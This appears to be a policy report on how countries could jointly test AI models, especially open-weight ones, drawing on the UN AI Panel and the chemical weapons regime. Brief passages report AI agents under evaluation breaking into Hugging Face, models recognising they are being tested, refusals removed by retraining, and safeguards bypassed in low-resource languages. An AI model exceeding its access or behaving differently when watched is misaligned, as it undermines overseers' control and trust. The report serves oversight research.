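Laboratories also need to agree on how to combine attempts into a score. A model that solves each puzzle in 20% of attempts scores 20% if the laboratory averages the attempts. If the laboratory counts a puzzle as solved when at least one of ten attempts succeeds, the same model scores about 89%.

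### What a shared protocol must fix

The network's first agreed guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), distinguishes how a model produces its answers from how testers score them. Scoring should always be the same, but instructions and settings may need to differ between models, because an instruction that suits one model can make another look weaker than it is. To accept the same score for the same model, two countries would need to settle at least the following.

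| Matter to settle | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Model | use identical weights at the same numerical precision, and name the software that runs them |
| Instructions | publish the full text, including any worked examples |
| Randomness | fix every setting that affects word choice |
| Limits | fix tokens, time and number of attempts |
| Tools | share one copy of the test computer, and confirm that each task is solvable |
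| Language | use one approved translation, checked by native speakers |
| Grading | use the same grader and have people check a sample in each language |
| Final score | state in advance how attempts combine |

The first rule is easier to follow for an open-weight model because each laboratory can check its copy of the model by computing a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Companies that host models sometimes compress them to save money, which can weaken them, and a developer can change a closed model without telling its users.

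If all the laboratories follow a fixed procedure, they may all reproduce the same underestimate. They could avoid this by working in two stages. Each would first use practice questions to search for the instructions and tools that produce the model's highest scores. They would then exchange their best methods, freeze them and run them all on questions that nobody had used for practice. The assessment body would report the highest score that a second laboratory could reproduce within an agreed margin.

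NAAIMES suggests, as a rough starting point, reserving 20 to 30% of questions for the final measurement. For Cybench that would leave 8 to 12 puzzles, far too few for a treaty threshold. Even 25 questions would give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points for a model that solves half of them, so the body would need much larger test sets. It could also check the testing laboratories by giving them all a model with known results, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does with test samples.

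So far the agreed guidance covers only automatically graded tests of what models can do. It leaves out safeguards, agents, specialist expertise and trials with human participants, which include most of the tests that matter for cyberattacks and weapons. After meeting in Seoul in July 2026, members planned to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

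A protocol also does little for a country that never runs the test. In all three exercises the leading institutes ran the models, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running one. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, which Singapore then ran and scored. It is unclear from the documents whether Canada and Kenya preferred this arrangement. In a treaty body, however, a government in that position would accept duties based on other countries' measurements. Giving every member the computing time to repeat a sample of the tests would be a fairly cheap remedy.

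### Public questions and secret ones

Anyone can repeat a test whose questions are public, but developers may train on those questions, either deliberately or by collecting them with other web text. The model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers. An agent with internet access may also look up the answers during the test. The network has added to this problem by posting the translated prompts from its second exercise online.

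Secret questions avoid this, but outsiders then have to trust whoever wrote them. A Chinese developer could reasonably ask whether an American institute had picked questions on which Chinese models do badly. Testers also have a reason to keep questions about biological and chemical weapons secret, since a good question may reveal something dangerous. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute argues for openness about a test's purpose and methods while withholding hazardous questions. Governments may withhold the results too. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a presidential order lets the director of the US National Security Agency decide when to share assessments of certain advanced models with developers and researchers.

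One option is for a neutral party to hold the questions. Each government would send it models or weights, and it would run the tests and publish only the scores. Singapore is a plausible host because it has helped lead every exercise and convenes the meetings with Chinese scientists, but China might object to a host that belongs to the network. Governments would still have to trust the custodian, and its store of questions would attract spies. Inspectors from each side could read the questions on the premises without taking copies, which would reduce the need for trust.

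Split custody requires less trust. China and the United States could each write 200 questions to a common specification and keep them secret from the other until the test. Suppose a Chinese model scores 60% on the Chinese half and 45% on the American half. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 10 points. If models from other countries show the same gap, the American questions are probably just harder. If only Chinese models show it, either their developers have seen the Chinese questions or one side has written questions that favour its own models. The scores alone would not show which explanation is right, but both governments would have a reason to investigate.

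The third option is to publish the method and keep the questions private. The body would release the specification, the grading rules and some sample questions, along with a digital fingerprint of the full set. After the test it could retire and publish some questions, and anyone could use the fingerprint to confirm that they came from the original set. A model that did much better on the published samples than on equally hard private questions had probably trained on the samples. Hazardous questions could never become public, so vetted scientists from several countries would have to check them. The network has a modest precedent for sharing private material, since France let Britain run France's internal hacking benchmark in the second exercise.

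These arrangements work best when the testers have the model's weights. When they test through a developer's interface, every question passes through the developer's computers and may end up in the next model's training data. Britain's institute tested Kimi K3.1 Pro that way, so Moonshot could have recorded everything sent to the model from the new cyber ranges. Running the weights on an isolated machine would have kept the questions inside the laboratory.

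## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The network of AI institutes has ten members but does not include China, whose developers publish most of the leading open-weight models. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a much wider membership, with 40 experts from 37 countries, including China, Russia and the United States. The panel reviews published research and runs no tests of its own. Its mandate excludes military matters, which makes any work on weapons awkward.

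### How the General Assembly set up the Panel

According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a UN advisory body proposed a scientific panel in September 2024, and governments accepted the idea that month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The Panel's founding document is resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

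Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments. The Secretary-General invites applications and proposes 40 people on the basis of expertise, region and gender, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. They chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

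The Panel's task is "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It publishes an annual summary report, which it presents at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting that the same resolution created. It also publishes thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. The Assembly wanted the work to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel may tell governments that a kind of model helps intruders break into networks, but it may not tell them to restrict it.

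Governments left the Panel's working methods open because they could not agree on them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries. Those countries wanted governments to have some say in the Panel's administration and a larger part in nominating experts, while wealthier countries opposed any channel for government influence. The Assembly provided little money. UN staff support the Panel within existing resources, and Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund have contributed voluntarily.

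### The vote on the members

The Secretary-General chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour, Newsday reported. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not record a vote.

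The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports countries' speeches about the Panel. The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian expert, citing close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment, as a core issue. Britain urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports and handling disagreements.

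American opposition is a practical problem for assessing open-weight models, because CAISI has published some of the best evidence on them and American companies hold much of the rest. Two American scientists sit on the Panel, but they cannot commit their government to sharing evidence.

Some members also have ties to companies whose models they might have to judge. Oweke counted four whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. Jian Wang, one of the two Chinese members, founded Alibaba Cloud, and Alibaba publishes the Qwen models. The resolution requires members to disclose such interests and keep the disclosures current, but it does not specify when a member must stand aside. The Panel may be able to produce a general annual report without a rule on recusal, but it would need one before judging a named model.

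### The preliminary report on open-weight models and testing

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published their *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The UN has posted the full text in English and French, and the executive summary in all six official UN languages. According to a UN transcript, Ressa said at the launch that the members had written the report in about six weeks, using figures up to May.

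The report represents a broad consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. A panel that works this way will tend to understate disputed dangers, and the biological danger is among those whose size is most disputed.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) accepts much of the case for open-weight models, including data privacy and local adaptation. But it rates a developer's ability to limit misuse of an open-weight model as "almost none", compared with "maximum but currently insufficient" for a closed one. It calls this difference a safety gap that governments need to address as open-weight models become capable of threatening national infrastructure. It adds that researchers consistently call for rigorous evaluation before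 publication, and that the UN could help coordinate standards.

The Panel describes the problems with testing in more detail. Models can memorise answers or recognise that they are being tested, and they get almost full marks on a growing number of tests. Agents are harder to assess. Developers also design most safety tests and decide which results governments see. The Panel concludes that, without independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill.

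The Panel also holds that testers should evaluate the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, not just the model. This makes sense for a closed product that its developer runs, but an open-weight model becomes part of a different system each time someone connects it to new tools or retrains it. Testers have to decide which of these systems to build, and a hostile user may later build a more dangerous one. The Panel does not discuss how to make that choice, although making it is the main problem in worst-case fine-tuning.

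### Cyberattacks, and biological and chemical misuse

The strongest evidence in the preliminary report concerns cyberattacks. The Panel describes how advanced models, tested before general release in 2026, found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One flaw had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a part of the video program FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. On CyberGym, a test in which an agent must reproduce known flaws in real software, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year.

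The Panel also reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. It calls this a 1,000% surge, but its figures imply a rise of at least 1,300%.

Most of this account relies on what Anthropic and Mozilla published about their own work, which is the sort of company evidence the Panel warns about. All the leading results come from closed models, and the Panel does not estimate capability lag, although CAISI had already published an estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A government reading the report would learn that leading models can find serious flaws, but not how soon anyone could download a model with the same ability.

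Biological and chemical attacks by non-State actors, such as criminals and terrorist groups, are among the subjects on which the Panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It states that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the extent of this risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberately created pandemic are poorly understood.

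That is a fair summary of uncertain evidence, though its first half is somewhat too confident. The trials of novices found a clear benefit in computer-based work but only a weak one in the laboratory, and neither trial tested whether anyone could deploy a weapon. The Panel's heading also mentions chemical technologies, but the text beneath it discusses only biological agents, so governments have learned almost nothing about chemical weapons from the Panel so far.

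### What the military exclusion leaves out

Negotiators tightened the limit on military subjects as they revised the resolution. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), from June, the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact. In the third revision, also from June, the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI. The fourth revision, from July, extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the Assembly adopted those words.

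The Panel reads this limit as ruling out work on chemical and biological misuse wherever it touches the military domain. The limit could be read more narrowly, because it appears in the resolution's preamble, while the paragraph that defines the Panel's work contains no exception. The preamble also refers to AI "for military purposes", and a general-purpose model that anyone can download was not made for military use. But the Panel has reason to be careful, because the Assembly can reconsider the Panel's mandate during the session that opens in September 2027, and a government that disliked a brief on weapons could cite the limit against the Panel.

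The Panel has not said how it would treat particular cases. Its reading seems to imply the following.

| Question about an open-weight model | Within the mandate? |
|---|---|
| Can it troubleshoot work with viruses after retraining? | yes, since the test does not depend on who the user is |
| Does it help a criminal or terrorist group? | yes |
| Does it help a state's biological or chemical weapons programme? | no |
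| Does it help a military unit attack networks? | no |
| Does it help a state-backed group attack hospitals? | unclear |

The Panel could therefore consider most of the tests described so far. Assessors can measure both capability and uplift for novices without reference to armies. The exclusion matters most when they estimate who could cause harm. Tse and colleagues attribute most of the danger from the largest open-weight models to well-resourced groups, and the best-resourced groups usually belong to states. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and the Panel would have to exclude findings of this kind.

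This division would be a problem for a treaty. A retrained model might give little help to novices but save a trained weapons team a year of work. The Panel could report the result for novices, but readers might then reasonably conclude that the model is fairly safe. To avoid misleading them, the Panel would at least have to list the kinds of attacker it had left out.

### Whether UNIDIR can fill the gap

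The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) studies weapons and international security, so it has no equivalent restriction. It has research programmes on AI, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, and produces technical briefs on new technologies for the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, November 2026) examines the growing risk of open-source AI spreading among malicious non-State actors, and why policy has not kept pace.

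The Panel may already cover that subject. The gap is in state programmes and military use, where UNIDIR's experience of disarmament would be more valuable. UNIDIR could write a companion paper to a Panel brief, explaining what the same test results mean for states' weapons programmes. Publishing the two together would give governments a fuller picture without changing the resolution.

However, UNIDIR could not replace the Panel. It is a policy research institute without a laboratory for testing models, and its authors lack the standing of experts appointed by the General Assembly. Its papers can inform negotiators, but a state that disliked a conclusion could dismiss it as one researcher's view. Much of the evidence on state weapons programmes is also secret, and UNIDIR has no more right to see it than the Panel does.

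### Three bodies that review evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio also chaired, does similar work with a different structure. The British government commissioned it, and UK AISI hosts the secretariat. According to Bengio (2026), more than 30 countries and organisations nominated advisers, who gave only technical feedback. IISD, a sustainable development research organisation, lists China but not the United States among the countries on the advisory panel.

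People most often compare the UN Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Oweke explains that governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers, while scientists remain responsible for assessing the evidence.

| | UN Panel | *International AI Safety Report* | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main report | every year | about once a year | every six or seven years |
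| Experts | the General Assembly appoints 40 | the chair leads the writing, with advisers whom governments nominate | scientists write, under leaders whom governments appoint |
| Governments' part in the text | none | their nominees comment on drafts | they review drafts and approve the summary |
| Tests of its own | none | none | none |

Government approval means that a country cannot easily disown a sentence it has publicly accepted when a treaty later depends on it. But approval is slow, and Oweke notes that it has become harder as climate change has become more political. It would be especially risky for AI models, because a government could delay a finding about its own country's leading developer until the weights were public. Bengio defended the UN Panel's approach at the launch, arguing that scientists distort the truth when they mix it with political preferences, and citing the dispute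 over the IPCC's summary as an example.

Even a yearly report is slow for this subject. If the Panel described a dangerous ability in a closed model in July, a lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent online between November and February, before the Panel's next annual report is due in May 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed this pattern. It was released in the autumn, and within a few weeks it matched a closed model from June in British tests.

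The IPCC does not need to take its own measurements because universities and public agencies publish most of the climate data it needs. AI developers own much of the important evidence about their models, so the quality of a review is limited by the tests that others choose to publish. The two AI reviews also do not independently confirm each other, because they share a chair and the UN Panel repeatedly cites the *International AI Safety Report*, including on the difficulty of controlling open models.

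### The Geneva Dialogue and what followed

Governments discussed the preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

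The resolution includes the development of open AI models among the Dialogue's subjects, but as something to encourage. CADE lists five recurring themes: unequal access to AI, investment in skills and computing, human rights, the protection of children, and international cooperation. The list does not include tests for dangerous abilities. The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, but no binding commitments.

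The Panel has since shown that it can respond quickly to a security problem. On 21 September it published a brief on a break-in at Hugging Face that summer by AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI. The Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes how the brief separates what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do. The UN did not review or approve the findings. The drawback of this speed is that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, as Oweke notes, and the Panel issued this one as an unedited advance version.

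In November the Panel turned to capacity-building, the subject China had asked it to prioritise. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the Panel's finding that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. The brief also favours test sets written with native speakers, which would help with the translation problems the network of institutes encountered.

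### What the Panel could do now

The Panel could write a thematic brief on open-weight models and dual-use capability without new authority. It has proposed future briefs on subjects including the environment, child safety and financial markets, but it has left the list open and offered to take on tasks from member states. The brief could compare the British and American cyber tests, OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning and the trials with novices, and state how confident the members are in each finding. It could also identify tests that nobody has run.

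The Panel may form working groups and consult outside experts informally, but commissioning tests is a harder case because its mandate is to analyse existing research. It could publish a specification for a missing test and invite universities or national institutes to carry it out with funding from a willing government. Once they published the results, the Panel could review them as existing research. A hostile government might call this a way around the mandate, and the members who wrote the specification should probably not judge the results.

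| Step | Authority it would probably need |
|---|---|
| Review published tests of open-weight models in a brief | the present mandate |
| Publish a specification that others may fund and use | the present mandate, though a state might object |
| Pay for tests, or run its own | a new resolution and a budget |
| Assess help to state weapons programmes | a new resolution |
| Obtain weights before release | the developer's consent, national law or a treaty |
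| Attach legal duties to a finding | a treaty |

A new General Assembly resolution could change the Panel's work and fund it, but it could not make Moonshot or Amazon hand over a model. At the July launch, a journalist asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. The co-chairs replied that recommendations were not their role. Ressa said that this restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

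Governments will soon have a chance to revise the mandate. The second Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs must seek agreement among governments on priorities for AI governance. Their conclusions will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens that September. The Assembly may also decide in that session whether the Panel continues. A proposal for testing powers would have to compete with developing countries' demands for computing power and training, and it would have a better chance if it offered those countries both.

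### A universal body or a small technical one

The argument for a universal body starts from the fact that anyone in any country can download an open-weight model. A country outside the system could host files that others had restricted, and its hospitals and power stations would be exposed to attacks by models it had not helped to assess. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, and observes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Their governments are unlikely to accept duties that depend on the findings of a group of countries with AI industries. Fudan University's commentary makes a similar case for a UN assessment, and argues that open models need stronger safeguards and independent testing. This suggests that a UN assessment has some support among Chinese academics.

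The arguments for a small technical body concern competence, secrecy and US participation. Testing a model the size of Kimi K3 takes specialists, hundreds of chips and a secure building, and the testers may have only days. The UN Panel's members include economists, a philosopher and a journalist, whose expertise is useful for an annual report on AI and society but not for retraining a model to remove its refusals. Sharing dangerous biological results with many governments would also increase the chance of a leak. A small body could include the United States, which objects to the UN's involvement in AI but still tests models with Britain.

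The small body is the stronger option for testing. Its weakness is legitimacy, especially if China is absent or other countries see only its conclusions. The UN Panel could help by reviewing the small body's methods and results and publishing its judgement for every government, with hazardous details removed. The Panel's present mandate would allow this review if the test results were public. The published British and American tests of Kimi K3 would be a practical place to start.

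## The Chemical Weapons Convention and its scientific advisers

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states, including China, Russia and the United States. Its agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, inspects factories, investigates alleged attacks and can get suspicious samples tested. The UN Panel also has a wide membership, but it has no laboratory. The convention's drafters had to ban weapons without banning the chemical industry, and an AI treaty would face much the same problem with open-weight models.

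### A ban by purpose and a list for inspectors

The Convention's ban depends on intended use, a rule that lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Under Article II of the Convention, a toxic chemical or an ingredient for making one is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. A waterworks may therefore keep chlorine to disinfect drinking water, even though chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon.

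The Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin. The ban therefore already covers toxic compounds that nobody has made yet, including any that an AI model designs.

Three lists annexed to the Convention, called schedules, identify the chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors may check. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) reproduces an OPCW paper with the criteria for each schedule. The quantities below come from the Convention's Verification Annex.

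| Schedule | Chemicals | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | developed or used as weapons, with little or no peaceful use | sarin | a country may hold one tonne in total, for a few permitted purposes, and must declare its facilities and open them to inspection |
| 2 | a significant risk, but with some commercial uses | thiodiglycol, used in inks | declaration above 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical, and inspection above ten times that amount |
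| 3 | made in large commercial quantities | phosgene, used in plastics | declaration above 30 tonnes a year, inspection above 200 tonnes |

The treaty needs both the criterion and the schedules. If it banned only listed chemicals, a weapons programme could evade the ban by choosing an unlisted one. The attackers who poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 used a nerve agent that was not on any schedule, but the criterion already made it illegal. The criterion alone would be very hard to enforce, because inspectors cannot see intent or visit every user of a toxic chemical. The schedules direct them to the sites that matter most and give them quantities to check. Quantities matter because a laboratory may need a few grams of sarin to test gas masks, but it would not need ten tonnes.

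An AI treaty could combine a ban on building or supplying models for attacks with a schedule of models that must be tested and reported. The schedule would account for most of the treaty's effect on open-weight models. Developers seldom publish a model in order to help attackers, so the ban would apply mainly to attackers, who are usually breaking the law already.

### Advisers who cannot change the treaty

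A Scientific Advisory Board advises the OPCW's Director-General. According to the OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), the Director-General appoints its 25 members from member states' nominees. Members serve as individuals for no more than two consecutive three-year terms, and may come from universities, companies or military organisations. The Board tries to reach conclusions by consensus and records minority views when it cannot. UNIDIR (2026) reports that speakers at an August meeting on scientific advice thought openly recording dissent was often more useful than forcing agreement.

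Board members must immediately disclose anything that could affect their impartiality. The Director-General then informs the other members and may ask the member to give up the activity or withdraw from the Board's work. This goes further than the UN Panel's disclosure rule, but it leaves much to one official's judgement.

The Board may advise on proposed changes to the schedules, but only a member state can propose one. Under the drug treaties, the World Health Organization can also start the process. The OPCW's arrangement protects the scientists from some political pressure, but a dangerous chemical that no government wants to raise can stay off the schedules. In an AI treaty, a government might be reluctant to propose a model from its own country, so it would be important that any other member could propose it.

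### How the Novichok agents joined the schedules

The Salisbury poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed. OPCW experts confirmed its identity. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury that June led to a death. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents to Schedule 1. The addition would be the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect.

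The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* sets out two procedures for revising the treaty. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all members, with none against, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. A simplified procedure covers administrative and technical changes to the annexes, including every change to the schedules. The dates below come mainly from the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

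| Step | Time allowed | What happened | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member state sends a proposal to the Director-General | no limit | 16 October 2018 | 0 |
| The Director-General evaluates its consequences | 60 days | 14 December 2018 | 59 |
| The Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, makes a recommendation | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019, in favour | 90 |
| Any member state may object | 90 days from the recommendation | one state objected | |
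| The Conference of all member states decides | its next session | 27 November 2019, adopted | 407 |
| The change takes effect | normally 180 days after notification | 7 June 2020 | 600 |

The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* identifies Russia as the objector. Without the objection, members would have approved the change by mid-April 2019, more than seven months earlier than they did. Under this procedure, an objection sends the proposal to the Conference, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus, so an objection is not a veto.

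Russia had made its own proposal in November 2018. According to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), another state objected, and Russia then held talks with the three Western governments and OPCW staff. In September 2019 it submitted a modified text that took account of the Director-General's evaluation. The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on the same day. It had to decide only whether the chemicals met the published criteria for Schedule 1, not who had carried out the Salisbury attack, which Russia and the United Kingdom still disagreed about.

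The Western proposal defined each family by a general formula that leaves parts of the molecule variable. A small change to a listed agent therefore usually produces another listed agent. An AI treaty would need a similar definition that covers retrained versions of a listed model.

### What the Board's experts found about AI

The UN Panel's first report had almost nothing on chemical weapons. The Board's temporary working group on AI, which worked throughout 2025, offers more. It had 15 members from 14 countries. The European Union and the United States helped fund it, and China hosted one of its meetings.

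In its final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), the group concluded that AI tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. It cited researchers who had adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model and used it to generate tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some of them related to known chemical weapons. These computer predictions do not show that anyone could make the molecules. The group also noted that thousands of possible relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal and fall outside current controls. The general purpose criterion bans them all as weapons, but inspectors have no list of them. The group suggested that the OPCW use AI to map these compounds and find production routes that avoid controlled ingredients.

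The group recommended keeping a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to open-source tools and others that the public can use without an identity check. It also wanted a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of queries or sensitive queries made anonymously. An open-weight model on a private machine leaves no such signs, so governments would have to rely on physical evidence such as purchases of ingredients and equipment. The group warned that this evidence may also become less complete, because remotely operated laboratories let customers order experiments without handling chemicals.

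The group worked from 26 presentations and published research. Half of its 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own verification work, staffing and training, and one is to hire data scientists and software engineers. The OPCW is therefore better placed to interpret tests of a model's chemical abilities than to run them. But the OPCW can study how models could help weapons programmes run by states, a subject the UN Panel believes it must leave out of its own work.

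### Laboratories that rival governments accept

When OPCW inspectors send a sample off-site, the treaty requires at least two designated laboratories to analyze it. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries. China, India, Russia, South Korea and the United States have two each, and Iran and Pakistan have one each.

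To be designated by the OPCW, a laboratory needs accreditation to an international quality standard and must keep passing the OPCW's proficiency tests. In each test, participants have to identify chemicals that the organisers have added to samples. *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* (2025), from the British defence laboratory Dstl, gives the time limit as 15 days from opening the samples. A laboratory's last three results must be three A's, or two A's and a B, and it normally has to take part at least once a year. A designated laboratory that fails may be suspended or lose its status, and in either case it receives no real samples.

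Four of the 29 laboratories were suspended in March 2026. They appear to be one of India's two laboratories and those of Japan, Poland and Romania, because only these had a recent grade of C or D. Laboratories in wealthy, politically well-connected countries can evidently fail too.

The OPCW (2026) also published the results of its latest environmental test. A South Korean laboratory helped prepare the samples, which contained seven chemicals, and a Spanish one helped evaluate the answers. Of the 25 regular participants, 12 earned an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D. Laboratories in China, Iran, Russia and the United States earned A's. Hungary's laboratory named all seven chemicals but received a D because its data did not sufficiently support any of the identifications. Laboratories that make errors must explain the cause and the remedy before they can enter the next test.

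The three-test rule is hard to meet. A laboratory whose chances in every test matched the overall results above, with a 48% chance of an A and a 32% chance of a B, would qualify only about a third of the time. A laboratory that earned an A 80% of the time and a B otherwise would qualify about 90% of the time.

Laboratories from rival states also help run the tests. For a biomedical test in 2026, the OPCW chose Britain's Dstl to help prepare the samples and a Chinese military medical laboratory to help evaluate the results (OPCW, 2025).

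### Accrediting AI evaluators

An assessment body could accredit national AI institutes in much the same way.

| OPCW laboratories | AI institutes |
|---|---|
| accreditation to a quality standard | audits of security, software and record-keeping |
| samples with chemicals that only the organisers know | models with abilities that only the organisers know |
| 15 days to report | a similar limit, since developers may publish within two weeks of launch |
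| no credit without sufficient data | no credit without settings and transcripts that others can use to repeat the result |
| three good results in a row | the same |
| no real samples after a failure | no unreleased weights after a failure |

Preparing the test models would be the hardest part. One option is to teach a model an invented science, such as the properties of fictional compounds, and then train it to refuse questions on the subject or answer them poorly. Institutes would have to find out how much of it the model had learned. The organisers would know the right answer, and the test would create no dangerous knowledge. One country's institute could prepare the model, and a rival country's institute could grade the reports.

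A good result would show that an institute can find hidden abilities, but not that it had found all of them in a real model. A chemist can usually report that a compound is absent above a certain concentration, but AI testers have no comparable detection limit because a better method may always reveal more abilities.

The rule for combining results should also differ. In a chemical weapons case, a false finding could lead to an unjust accusation against a government, so it makes sense to require two laboratories to find the same substance independently. For an open-weight model awaiting release, a missed danger may be worse than a false finding because nobody can reverse the release. Suppose two institutes each have an independent 80% chance of finding a dangerous ability. Both will find it 64% of the time, but at least one will find it 96% of the time. The body could accept a finding from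 either institute once the other had reproduced it with the same method. Repeating a known method is much easier than discovering it, so the body would keep most of the higher detection rate while still guarding against false findings.

### Handling dangerous findings

The Board meets in closed session, and its members sign individual secrecy agreements. Only staff whom the Director-General has cleared for the purpose may assist when members discuss confidential information. Under Article XV, member states cannot use the simplified procedure to change the general principles for handling confidential information or the measures that protect secrets during inspections. A government that opens a factory to inspectors therefore knows that other governments cannot easily weaken those protections later. AI developers would want a similar guarantee before handing over unreleased weights.

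The OPCW publishes each laboratory's proficiency test results and, once a test is over, the chemicals used in it. After the Salisbury poisoning, it released a public summary confirming Britain's identification of the poison and put the chemical's name and structure in a classified report for member states. An AI body could likewise publish the level of ability it found, its confidence in that finding and the kind of attacker it assumed. It could give governments the details they need for defence. The prompts, transcripts and retrained weights could stay at the institute that produced them, where accredited scientists from another country could inspect them without taking copies.

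Scheduling can disclose sensitive information, because companies and customs officers need to read the list to comply with it. The 2019 decisions put the formulas of the Novichok families into a public document. If an AI schedule named a model as unusually helpful for biological weapons, attackers would know which one to download. The body should therefore try to reach its findings before release, when publicity does less harm.

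### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans weapons by purpose, but it has no schedules, inspectors or designated laboratories. Talks on a binding protocol to strengthen it collapsed in 2001 after years of negotiation. If a body found that a model was dangerously useful for growing viruses, it would have no biological counterpart to the OPCW to tell.

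In 2022 the member states of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) decided to develop a mechanism for reviewing science and advising them, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025), an observer's report on the talks, describes proposals from the chair modelled on the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. UNIDIR describes the current plan as a body open to every member state and a smaller reporting committee. Speakers at its August meeting agreed that any such mechanism should only advise.

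Gathering the scientists is probably the easy part of setting up a scientific advisory body. In February 2024, IAP, a network of science academies, held a trial of such a body with 38 experts from 32 countries, using AI as the test question. The experts called for continuous review of AI's effects on biology.

Agreement among governments has been slower. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by late August 2026 delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the working group's draft report. The science body would report to member states every year, and the five-yearly review conference would receive a compilation. Delegates had not settled the role of consensus or what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict of interest. Only the United States had not accepted wording on the geographical and gender balance of experts, while Iran and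 Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and it reports to a review conference in 2027. The chair wants that conference to put the decisions into effect immediately, because the next one is not due until 2032.

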